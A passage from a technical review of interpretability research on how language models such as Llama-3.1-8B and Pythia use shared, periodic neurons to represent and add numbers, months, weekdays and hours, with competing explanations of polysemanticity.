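2. Apply the successor head's matrix to the result and convert it into probabilities for the next token. Normally, "37" should do well.
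3. Repeat this with one neuron of the MLP layer removed, and record how much the probability of "37" falls.
4. Do the same for the other numerals and neurons, and rank the neurons by the damage their removal causes.

They then plotted the activations of the 16 most important neurons across the numerals. Many rose and fell at regular intervals, and the most common period was 10. The seventh most important neuron, for example, peaked at numerals ending in 0, the tenth at those ending in 4 and the fifteenth at those ending in 5. The most important neuron responded to odd numbers, and slightly more strongly to those ending in 1.

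The eighth and sixteenth neurons both peaked at numerals ending in 6. The direction for a final digit of 6 is therefore spread over at least two neurons, and erasing this information would require removing both. When Gould and colleagues passed the neurons' write vectors through the successor head, the result favoured the next numerals. A neuron for numerals ending in 6 would favour 7, 17 and 27 together, so other neurons would have to supply the tens digit.

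The ranking covers only this short path, and the complete model may have other ways to produce "37". The ranking may also favour neurons that respond to many numerals. If it averages over all 100 tokens, a neuron that helps with every odd number can affect 50 of them, while one that helps only with numerals ending in 6 can affect ten.

More importantly for the question of shared neurons, this sweep used only numerals. The neurons with peaks at 6, 16 and 26 could represent a quantity, but they could also represent the written digit "6", which all three numerals end with. A probe that Gould and colleagues trained on numerals also worked on months and other sequences, but it combined the outputs of the whole layer. The individual neurons still need to be tested on "six", "sixth" and "June", which have the same position as "6" but do not contain the digit. Strong activations on all three would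 be evidence that the neurons respond to position, and activations near zero would be evidence that they respond to the written digit.

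## Twenty-eight neurons that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues tested whether numerals and months depend on the same neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in one MLP layer whose removal makes the model much worse at both ordinary addition and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The neurons appear to compute 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into "February". This is the most direct causal evidence so far that different ordered sequences share individual neurons.

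### The questions and the model's accuracy

The study used three cyclic tasks and one with plain numbers. Each cyclic question gives a starting point and an offset of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. The last two columns separate questions whose sum stays within the first cycle from those whose sum goes past its end.

| Task | Example | All prompts | Within the cycle | Past its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
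| Months | six months after August | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | three days after Friday | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | four hours after 13:00 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |
| Addition | 6+8= | 97.2% | – | – |

With offsets of at most one cycle, accuracy rises to 82% for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Nearly all the mistakes come from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as "four months after November". If the model answered by moving around a circle of months, that question should be no harder than "four months after January". The model also does badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, although the cyclic questions require the same calculation.

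### Finding the part of the residual stream that holds the answer

Unlike ordinary activation patching, distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only the part of a vector that lies in a small subspace, and learns which subspace to use.

Suppose the model is answering "two months after April", where the answer is June, and the researcher copies from a run on "six months after October". If the subspace holds the starting month and nothing else, the answer should change to December, which is two months after October. If it holds the offset, the answer should change to October, six months after April. The copying step is

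*h*(new) = *h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*(source) − *R*ᵀ*h*)

where *h* is the residual stream vector in the run being changed and the columns of *R* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the copying produces the expected answers. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on 512 others.

The experiments focused on the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Just before the MLP of layer 18 (counting from zero), copying the starting month gave the expected answer for 93.4% of test pairs, and copying the offset did so for 97.5%. Just after that MLP, copying the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but copying a new subspace for the answer worked for 85.2% of pairs. Weekdays and hours gave similar results, so the model seems to combine the two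 inputs in this MLP.

Plain addition differs slightly in that the two summands were already hard to separate before the MLP, with success rates of 61.7% and 63.8%. After the MLP, the subspace for the sum worked for 96.6% of pairs. The answer subspaces have 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and addition, out of the 4,096 in the residual stream.

DAS searches for a subspace that makes the copying work, so a high score does not prove that the model normally uses that subspace. Removing neurons is a separate check.

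### How 28 neurons passed the threshold

A neuron can affect the answer subspace only by writing to it. Feucht and colleagues therefore scored each of the roughly 14,000 neurons in the layer by how much of its write vector *d* lies in the subspace:

ω = |*R*ᵀ*d*| / |*d*|

The score is 1 if the write vector lies entirely in the subspace and 0 if the vector is perpendicular to it. A random vector would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. The researchers kept neurons that scored above 0.4, which gave 16 for months, 15 for weekdays, 26 for hours and 28 for addition.

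The addition set contains all the neurons from the other three sets except one hours neuron. This is far more overlap than chance would produce, since two unrelated sets of 16 and 28 neurons from this layer would share 0.03 neurons on average. The 28 neurons make up about 0.2% of the layer.

The researchers chose the threshold by eye, using the scores for addition, so the exact number 28 has no special significance. But the overlap does not depend on that choice, since the scores for any two tasks have a correlation of at least 0.70 across the whole layer. A neuron with a score of 0.4 still has most of its write vector outside the subspace, where it may have effects that the study did not examine.

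### Removing the 28, and removing everything else

The next table compares the model's normal accuracy with its accuracy under three interventions on layer 18. The researchers set every neuron except the 28 to zero in the first, set only the 28 to zero in the second, and reversed the sign of the 28 activations in the third. The figures for cyclic sequences cover offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs reversed | Chance |
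|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons does much more damage than removing the other 14,000 or so. The result holds for months as well as numerals, which the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments could not show. For offsets of 13 to 24 months, keeping only the 28 neurons even raised accuracy from 64.9% to 70.8%.

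With the 28 neurons removed, the model still does far better than chance, so other neurons or layers must contribute to the sum. Reversing the neurons' signs is worse than removing them because it supplies wrong information instead of none. If a group of neurons represents a remainder as an angle, reversing all their signs moves it to the opposite side of the circle. With period 10, a remainder of 2 would become 7.

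Small sets of neurons can also explain some tasks outside arithmetic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of its preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. This makes it less surprising that a set of 28 could explain one step of addition.

### Six periods and two parity neurons

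To find out what the neurons represent, Feucht and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum. For months, they used the sum before wrapping, so "six months after August" counts as 14. The averages rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each neuron has a similar pattern in all four tasks. The addition neurons that did not pass the threshold for months or weekdays have the longer periods, which are less useful for those tasks because their sums are small.

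A neuron's write vector also lies mostly in the plane of the Fourier feature with the same period as its activation. The planes for different periods are almost perpendicular, so the period-5 neurons can set the angle for period 5 without disturbing the angle for period 10.

These periods suit decimal numbers, and none of them is 7, 12 or 24. Earlier, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reported a circular representation for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Neuron 8409, which has period 10, responds in the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June". Since "June" contains no digit, a response to the written digit does not explain this behavior, though it could have explained the period-10 neurons in Pythia.

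Because of their periods, these neurons also don't respond consistently to February. "One month after January" has the sum 2, and "six months after August" has the sum 14. Both answers are February, but on a circle of period 10 the sums are at 72 and 144 degrees. "Four months after August" has the sum 12, so it is at the same angle as "one month after January", although its answer is December.

Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. Feucht and colleagues describe neuron 10297 as an "odd neuron" that responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and neuron 1712 as an "even neuron" that responds when two even numbers give an even sum. Within the answer subspace, their write vectors point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.997). But neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons push the residual stream in opposite directions.

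Period 2 needs only two opposite directions, 0 degrees for even sums and 180 degrees for odd sums. When the researchers removed only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. For "six months after August", the correct answer is February and its neighbours are January and March.

### Four hours after 18:00

The starting hour is 18 and the offset is 4, so the sum is 22. To place 22 on a circle of period *T*, divide by *T*, take the remainder, and multiply by 360/*T*:

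- Period 2: the remainder is 0, so the angle is 0 degrees.
- Period 5: the remainder is 2, so the angle is 2 × 72 = 144 degrees.
- Period 10: the remainder is 2, so the angle is 2 × 36 = 72 degrees.
- Period 20: the remainder is 2, so the angle is 2 × 18 = 36 degrees.

For each period, several neurons add their write vectors, scaled by their activations, to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues projected these vectors onto the four planes for this prompt and found that their sums point in roughly the right directions, so no single neuron has to represent 22.

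The next table shows how far some wrong sums are from 22 on each circle. A distance of 0 means that the wrong sum and 22 are at the same point on that circle, so its period does not distinguish them.

| Wrong sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 180° | 72° | 36° | 18° |
| 20 | 0° | 144° | 72° | 36° |
| 17 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 90° |
| 12 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 180° |
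| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Period 2 rules out all odd sums, including 21. Period 5 leaves 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. Together, the two periods leave only sums that end in 2. Period 10 excludes nothing further in principle, but it provides a second measurement in case the others are imprecise. Period 20 then rules out 12, 32 and 52.

A circle of period 100 has a different angle for every sum from 0 to 99, but 21 and 22 are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would confuse them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 account by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, gives this lack of precision as the likely reason for the circles with shorter periods.

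The sums in the hours task run from 1 to 71, and the four periods together narrow them to 2, 22, 42 and 62. As times of day, these are 02:00, 22:00, 18:00 and 14:00. Period 50 could separate them, because it puts them at about 14, 158, 302 and 86 degrees. But for this prompt, the neurons with periods 50 and 100 have activations close to zero, so something other than these 28 neurons must help the model choose 22:00. It could be neurons just below the threshold, or a rough estimate of the sum's size already in the residual stream.

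### How gates combine the two inputs

Each of the 28 neurons is gated, so its activation is the product of a gate term and an up term. Multiplication is useful for adding angles. If the starting hour has angle α and the offset has angle β, then

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each term on the right multiplies a quantity that depends only on the start by one that depends only on the offset. A gated neuron can approximate this product by reading one quantity with its gate vector and the other with its up vector. SiLU distorts the gate term, so the model would need several neurons to get close to the right total. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the neurons use multiplication this way, but they did not check the weights against the formula.

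They call a neuron split if its gate and up vectors read different inputs. For example, neuron 8887 has period 5. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up term is active when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. It should therefore respond strongly to "six hours after 15:00" but not to "seven hours after 14:00", though both add up to 21. The neuron represents a combination of inputs, and the sum appears only when its output is combined with that of the other period-5 neurons.

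In a mixed neuron, both vectors read both inputs, as in neuron 8409. The researchers count 17 of the 28 neurons as split in the hours task. They call a neuron split if each vector overlaps with one input's subspace at least 50% more than with the other's. This rule does not require the two vectors to favour different inputs, so it may overcount split neurons. In plain addition, all 28 are mixed, perhaps because the model has partly combined the two summands before layer 18.

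### Patching sums between months and addition

If the model uses the same calculation for months and addition, it should be able to use a result from one in the other. Feucht and colleagues copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into unrelated prompts of the form "a+b=". They expected the model to output 14, because August is the eighth month, and it often did. Across month questions, more than 60% of these interventions gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave the name of a month.

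Sums of 9 and 21 both give "September", but patching makes the model output 9 in the first case and 21 in the second. So at layer 18 the model has the sum but has not yet reduced it to a position in the year.

Patching can recover the right sum even when the model gives the wrong month. The sum for "twenty months after October" is 30, which corresponds to June. In 63% of the interventions from questions the model had answered incorrectly, the patched output was the correct sum, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

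The periods explain the extra 100. All six divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. The 28 neurons cannot distinguish these sums by angle, even in ordinary addition, so the model must get the hundreds digit from somewhere else. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the hundreds digit is never supplied on month questions because the sums are so small.

Patching also works in the other direction, from plain addition into the cyclic tasks. For example, patching from "6+8=" into any month question should give "February", because 14 − 12 = 2. At layer 18, the success rate was at least 40% for all three cyclic tasks, and for months it was close to the model's normal accuracy on sums of the same size.

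### Steering with probes that never saw a month

The researchers also trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's angle, trying every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for the same six periods. The researchers then used these probes to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours.

For example, in "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To change the answer to June, the researchers set the angle for each period to the angle for 6. In the months task, they did this for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. On average, this moved most of the probability to the intended answer. Because the probes were trained only on numerals, this is good evidence that the model uses the same directions across tasks.

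To steer the model, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than they are in normal runs. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The model may also get the sum from other sources, and the enlarged circles may be needed to outweigh them.

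### The missing circle of months

Language models often represent months and weekdays as circles, and Feucht and colleagues found such circles in Llama at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they did not find one until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. The circle of months therefore seems to play no part in the addition at layer 18.

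*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account with a study of a related calendar task. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that compare two intervals. One sentence places a conference between January 13 and March 13, says that interval is as long as one starting on May 13, and stops where the model should continue with "July". The model has to infer the two-month offset from the first pair of dates. The researchers varied all three months and isolated the part of the last token's vector that depends on the three together.

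From about layer 18, that part varies mainly with the answer modulo 12, and removing it sharply lowers accuracy. This agrees with Feucht and colleagues about where the answer emerges. The modulo-12 pattern fits less well with a base-10 sum, because a model that had only computed 14 would still have to subtract 12. The difference could come from the task. Going from October to March is either five months forward or seven months back, so the model may have to wrap the offset before adding it. The study did not examine individual neurons, so it does not show whether the 28 have a role in this task.

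### What the experiments leave open

All the cyclic questions require counting forward. The study did not test "four months before July" or the number of months between July and September. It also left out ordinals and letters, so we do not know whether the same neurons help find the item three places after "second" or "B". The measurements come from the end of a question, so they do not show how the neurons respond to "February" or "2" in isolation.

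The results for weekdays are particularly unclear. Months have an obvious numbering, but a week can start on Sunday or Monday. Patching from weekdays into addition gave sums that were four too high, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge they cannot explain this. The ablations still show that the model needs these neurons to answer weekday questions, but not that it assigns each weekday a consistent number.

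The set of 28 is probably missing some neurons with long periods. When the researchers kept only these 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the extra addition mistakes came from prompts where both summands were large. They did not study how later layers convert 14 into "February", the step where Llama makes most of its mistakes with months.

The biggest gap for our purposes is that the study does not report how the 28 neurons behave in ordinary text, such as news articles, computer code or novels. They could also respond to something unrelated to sequences, such as HTTP requests, which would make them polysemantic under even the strictest definition. The researchers repeated the ablations with reworded questions, including one about a flight and one about a baby's due date, but these were all still addition questions. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy for every wording. The largest drop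 was for a reworded weekday question, from 95.2% to 50.0%. Accuracy on the due-date question was only 18.8% before the neurons were removed and 13.2% after.

Searching unlabelled text for passages where the 28 neurons are active could reveal other functions they have. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports a similar search for three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence of fixed length remains. The heads also helped with tasks the researchers had not anticipated, such as laying out text tables and predicting the end of a tweet quoted in a news article.

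### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had described arithmetic in the closely related Llama3-8B rather differently. They argued that the model adds and subtracts with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely, rather than with a single procedure.

Using activation patching on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly, which makes 3,200 neurons for each arithmetic operation. They sorted these into types by comparing the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a rule would select. The main types were:

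- Range neurons, which respond when an input or the result lies in an interval. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180.
- Modulo neurons, which respond to a particular remainder, such as all even numbers.
- Pattern neurons, which respond to particular digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.

The researchers assigned 91% of the neurons to at least one type, counting a neuron as a match if at least 60% of the prompts fit. When they removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the prompts that its rule covered, and by less on other prompts.

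The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that responds to all sums ending in 2 could count as a heuristic for Nikankin and colleagues and as part of a period-10 Fourier feature for Feucht and colleagues. The studies disagree mainly about whether these neurons form a system. The layer 18 neurons seem to form one, so "bag of heuristics" describes them poorly. Neurons with the same period write to a common plane, and their combined output points to the right remainder.

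Nikankin and colleagues' account may describe the model as a whole better, because they covered half its layers, whereas Feucht and colleagues selected neurons in one layer that write to one subspace. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism. Range neurons could help the 28 neurons distinguish 114 from 14, since a neuron that responds only to sums above 100 would respond to just one of them. This is a conjecture, as neither study tested the two groups of neurons together.

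Nikankin and colleagues found no modulo neurons for divisors of 16 or more, apart from the multiples of 100 that they treated as patterns, while Feucht and colleagues report neurons with periods 20 and 50. The way Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons may explain the discrepancy. A neuron whose activation rises and falls smoothly over 20 numbers responds to many neighbouring remainders, so it would not match a rule for just one of them.

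In the earlier study, the important neurons for any two arithmetic operations overlapped by 54% on average, as a share of all the neurons in either set. If the same holds for months, some of the 28 neurons would help with questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and others would not. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) likewise favours an account of addition based on angles, but like the study by Nikankin and colleagues, it covers numbers and does not test months.

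### Little overlap in Qwen

Nobody appears to have repeated the neuron ablations in a second model. The closest comparison is *Artificial Unintelligence?*, in which Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied months, weekdays, clock positions, musical notes and other cycles in Qwen2.5-7B. For each of seven tasks, they searched one MLP layer for a small set of neurons that could reproduce most of that layer's effect on the task. The median overlap between two tasks' sets, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was 0.122. By the same measure, the months and addition sets in Llama overlap by 16/28, or 0.57.

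But the sets in Qwen were partly interchangeable. Desai and Pendharkar switched off one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then gave those neurons activation values from the first task. This restored much of the lost performance if both tasks moved the same number of steps in the same direction. When the steps didn't match, recovery was 0.651 lower on a scale where 1 means full recovery.

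These results do not contradict the Llama study. The search in Qwen looked for the smallest sufficient set of neurons, so if several neurons do similar work, it could pick different ones for each task. The interchange test suggests that this happened. It counted only cases where switching off the first task's neurons affected the second task, so the second task was using neurons that its own set had left out. The sets were also imperfect, since only three of the seven still met the researchers' standard on new prompts.

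Desai and Pendharkar ran the same experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only ten comparisons met their criteria, too few to draw a conclusion. It is therefore unclear whether the greater overlap in Llama comes from the model or from the way Feucht and colleagues chose their neurons.

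## Why one neuron responds to several sequences

The Llama experiments show that months and numerals can depend on the same neurons, but not why training produces such neurons. There are at least four possible explanations. The model may have more features than neurons, so unrelated features have to share neurons (superposition). The neuron may represent position, which every ordered sequence has. It may belong to a periodic code for numbers that the model reuses for months. Or a number feature and a month feature may have formed on the same neuron by chance early in training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has measured how much each competing cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained model.

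### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and rebuild all five. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together, and a ReLU at the output removes much of the remaining interference.

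Another of their networks passed ten features through five neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were active on at least half of inputs, but all five represented mixtures of features when the features were active on 8% of inputs or fewer.

Two neurons can illustrate how two features can still be read separately when neurons mix them. Let *n* be the strength of a number feature and *m* the strength of a month feature. Neuron A computes *n* + *m*, and neuron B computes *n* − *m*.

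| Text | *n* | *m* | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "February" | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| "2 February" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both neurons mix the two features, so someone who looked only at neuron A would call it polysemantic. But a later layer can recover both features exactly, because *n* = (A + B)/2 and *m* = (A − B)/2. The directions for numbers and months, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes but are perpendicular to each other, so Shi and colleagues don't count this case as superposition.

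The table also assumes that a neuron's activation can be −1. Llama's gated neurons allow this, but a ReLU neuron would output 0 for "February". A later layer could still compute *n* as B and *m* as A − B, which gives the right values for "2" and for "February". For "2 February", however, these formulas would give *n* = 0 and *m* = 2, even though the text contains both a number and a month.

Superposition begins when we add a third feature, such as Korean text, without adding a neuron. Shi and colleagues show that with the three directions 120 degrees apart, a ReLU readout recovers any one feature perfectly if the other two are absent. If a number and a month are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel out, and the result is the same as for an input with no features.

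There is good evidence that real language models store some features this way. For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), researchers trained probes on Pythia models for 21 two-word phrases, such as "prime factors" and "social security". They found many neurons that distinguished a phrase almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

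Hundreds of directions can share one neuron. Anders (2024), in *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, used an SAE with 32,768 directions to study a small model trained on children's stories. The same neuron had the largest weight in 475 of those directions, including ones for story openings, excitement and verbs ending in "-ing". Most of the directions Anders looked at were spread over more than ten neurons, so even the neuron with the largest weight could be a small part of a direction.

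If superposition explains why a neuron responds to both numbers and months, we would expect the neuron to respond to unrelated things too. We may not find them by looking only at its strongest activations, since many neurons in some of Elhage and colleagues' networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others.

### The problem with dates

Sharing a neuron causes the least interference between features that rarely occur together, but numbers and months often do, as in "2 February". When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never occurred together, the networks placed them in opposite directions. They placed features that always occurred together in perpendicular directions if there was room.

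A small example from Shi and colleagues can be extended to show how much co-occurrence matters. The feature *n* is 1 when the input contains a number and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the same for months. Each is present with probability *p*. A single value *h* = *n* − *m* stores both features, so a positive *h* means a number and a negative *h* means a month. Errors occur only when both are present, because the features cancel and the readout misses them. If the features are independent, the average squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for storing numbers alone and ignoring months. With *p* = 0.01, storing both makes the error 50 times smaller.

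Suppose that a fraction *c* of months occur with a number. The error from sharing becomes 2*cp*, so sharing gives a lower error than ignoring months only if *c* is below one half. *c* would be close to 1 in a table of dates but might be low in a novel.

Superposition is a better explanation for numbers and months sharing a neuron in an early layer than in a late one. In the first MLP layer of Pythia, the vector at each token holds information about that token only, so "2" and "February" are never present together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* similarly argues that phrases are well suited to superposition because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token. By layer 10 of GPT-2, however, the vector at "March" may also hold information about a nearby number.

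Features that often occur together may also merge. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two correlated features, *a* and *b*, but room for only one, it kept (*a* + *b*)/√2 and dropped (*a* − *b*)/√2. In the example above, the model would keep neuron A and lose neuron B. It could then no longer distinguish numbers from months at that point in the network, and neuron A would represent something like "part of a date".

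*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes the related argument that the directions SAEs learn become polysemantic because features often occur together, whether or not the features are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present on half of all inputs occur together on a quarter of them, but their correlation is zero. An SAE could therefore learn a single direction for dates even if the language model represents numbers and months separately.

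More recent work suggests that co-occurrence can even be a reason for features to share neurons. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and rebuild lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Overlap between the representations of related words helped the networks rebuild them. For example, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" made "Christmas" easier to recover when both were present. For 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network rebuilt that word better from the whole passage than from "Beatles" alone.

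This helpful kind of overlap was most common when the networks' compressed layer had few dimensions relative to the number of features, or when training penalised large weights. It weakens the objection about dates but doesn't explain why an individual neuron would respond to both features. The compressed layer has no nonlinearity, so its axes have no special role, and the results are about overlapping directions in general.

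Numbers and months may also be too common to have to share dimensions with other features. In the simple model of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), many features get either a full dimension or none, depending on their importance. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) similarly finds that a toy network represents more frequent features better. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged their compressed layer, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped. We might therefore expect sharing in a large model to be mostly among rarer features. This objection is weaker for individual items such as "eleventh" and "47", which are much rarer than numbers as a whole.

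### A shared abstraction

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference between features incidental when the features seldom occur together, and structural when they share a subspace because they are related. "2", "second" and "February" are related by their position in a sequence, and a neuron may respond to all three because it represents that position.

Suppose the vectors for "two", "second" and "February" share a component for position 2, and each has another component for its kind of sequence. A neuron whose read vector matches the shared component and is perpendicular to the others will activate equally on all three words. On this account, the neuron carries one feature, and it looks polysemantic only because observers classify the words by sequence.

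A model needs to track its position in a sequence to predict the next item. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something, such as the word "cat", is present, from value-coding features, which represent a quantity. To show that a task can produce value-coding features without co-occurrence, they trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one US city to another. They used 1,000 cities and showed the network each pair only once.

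The network learned something close to a map. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. A language model could likewise learn position in a sequence because its tasks require it, though it must also use its limited neurons for many other tasks.

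Researchers have also given real neurons misleading first labels. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes neurons that responded to the names of particular types of athlete. Averaging their activations for every token in the vocabulary showed that most responded to words about a sport in general, not only to names. The exception was a supposed hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

If this explanation is right, the neuron should respond to items that were not used to find it, such as "B" and "Tuesday", but not to "3" or "March". The main objection is that people can find an abstraction to fit almost any list. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts with the highest activations along random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as they did for real neurons. The evidence for "these are all second in order" is therefore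 weak if someone thinks of it after seeing the list, and much stronger if they propose it first and then correctly predict the response to "Tuesday".

### A periodic code

A neuron can also respond to several sequences because it represents a position's remainder after division by 10. Suppose the model encodes position *i* as a Fourier feature of period 10:

(cos(2π*i*/10), sin(2π*i*/10))

Position 2 is at 72 degrees. Let the neuron's read vector point at the same angle, so that *r* = (cos 72°, sin 72°). The dot product is then

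cos(2π*i*/10) cos 72° + sin(2π*i*/10) sin 72° = cos(2π(*i* − 2)/10)

With a constant *b* of −0.5 and a ReLU, the activation is

*a*(*i*) = max(0, cos(2π(*i* − 2)/10) − 0.5)

At *i* = 2, the cosine is 1 and the activation is 0.5. At 1 and 3, the cosine is cos 36°, or about 0.81, which gives an activation of 0.31. At 0 and 4, the cosine is also about 0.31, which is below the threshold, so the activation is zero. The pattern repeats every ten positions:

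| Numerals | Months | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 12, 22 | February, December | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 11, 13, 21, 23 | January, March, November | 0.31 |
| 4 to 10, 14 to 20 | April to October | 0 |

This neuron responds to the months from November to March, but less strongly to "January" than to "December" or "February". A neuron for winter should respond to "January" at least as strongly as to those two months, so the label "winter neuron" doesn't fit, though a researcher who saw only the months might use it. This neuron would also respond to "12", "twelfth" and "L", the twelfth letter.

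This neuron's activation alone does not determine the angle. An activation of 0.31 could mean a remainder of 1 or 3, and zero could mean any of seven remainders. A second neuron, centred on 4, separates 1 from 3 because its activation is 0.31 at 3 and zero at 1. Five neurons centred on 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are enough to identify all ten remainders. An even remainder activates one of them at 0.5, and an odd remainder activates the two on either side at 0.31 each.

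This code makes the testable prediction that the same neuron responds to "February" and "December". Such an odd pairing would be hard to dismiss as a pattern found afterwards. It would also distinguish this code from one that places the twelve months on a circle, where a neuron centred on February with the same threshold would respond to January, February and March but not to December.

The period-10 neurons in Pythia and the Llama neurons that add numbers and months already provide some support for periodic codes. Gould and colleagues also describe a direction present in "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". However, the Llama results concern sums at the end of a question, and Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the month token itself. The code may therefore apply only when the model is about to calculate.

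### Accidents of training

Features may also share a neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, by Lecomte and colleagues, shows that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, and calls it incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron may respond slightly to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both responses. The researchers find that regularisation (a penalty that favours certain kinds of solution) and noise in the neurons can each lead to this result.

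An accidental overlap between two features should survive training more easily if it does little harm. If the features never occur together, training may not separate them. It should separate features that often occur together, because the overlap would cause errors on those inputs. Dates, which often combine months and numbers, are therefore a problem for this explanation as well.

The chance of an overlap depends on how many neurons respond to each feature. Suppose that in a GPT-2 layer of 3,072 neurons, 100 respond to numerals, 100 to months and 100 to ordinals, and that the three sets are independent. By chance, about three neurons would respond to both numerals and months, so a researcher who searched for such neurons would probably find one. We would expect only about 0.1 neurons to respond to all three, so even a few of these would be difficult to explain by chance alone.

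The threshold for a response also affects how many neurons appear to respond to several sequences. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts the top 30% of neurons as salient for each class of text. By that standard, the two classes in a dataset of film reviews shared more than 60% of their salient neurons in GPT-2. Many neurons will count as responding to both months and numerals under a criterion this loose, whatever the cause.

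Retraining the model from a different random starting point is a direct test, because an accidental overlap should usually disappear. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly trained ten small networks in each condition and compared the angles between their feature directions. The arrangements had an average correlation of 0.17 to 0.18 between networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the inputs.

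Retraining a model would not always show whether a neuron responds to several sequences by accident or because of superposition, since superposition can also group uncorrelated features differently each time. But numbers and months are correlated, so superposition is more likely to group them together again. Widening the layer would provide another clue, because superposition is unnecessary when a model has enough neurons, while some accidental overlaps should remain.

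### Tests that separate the explanations

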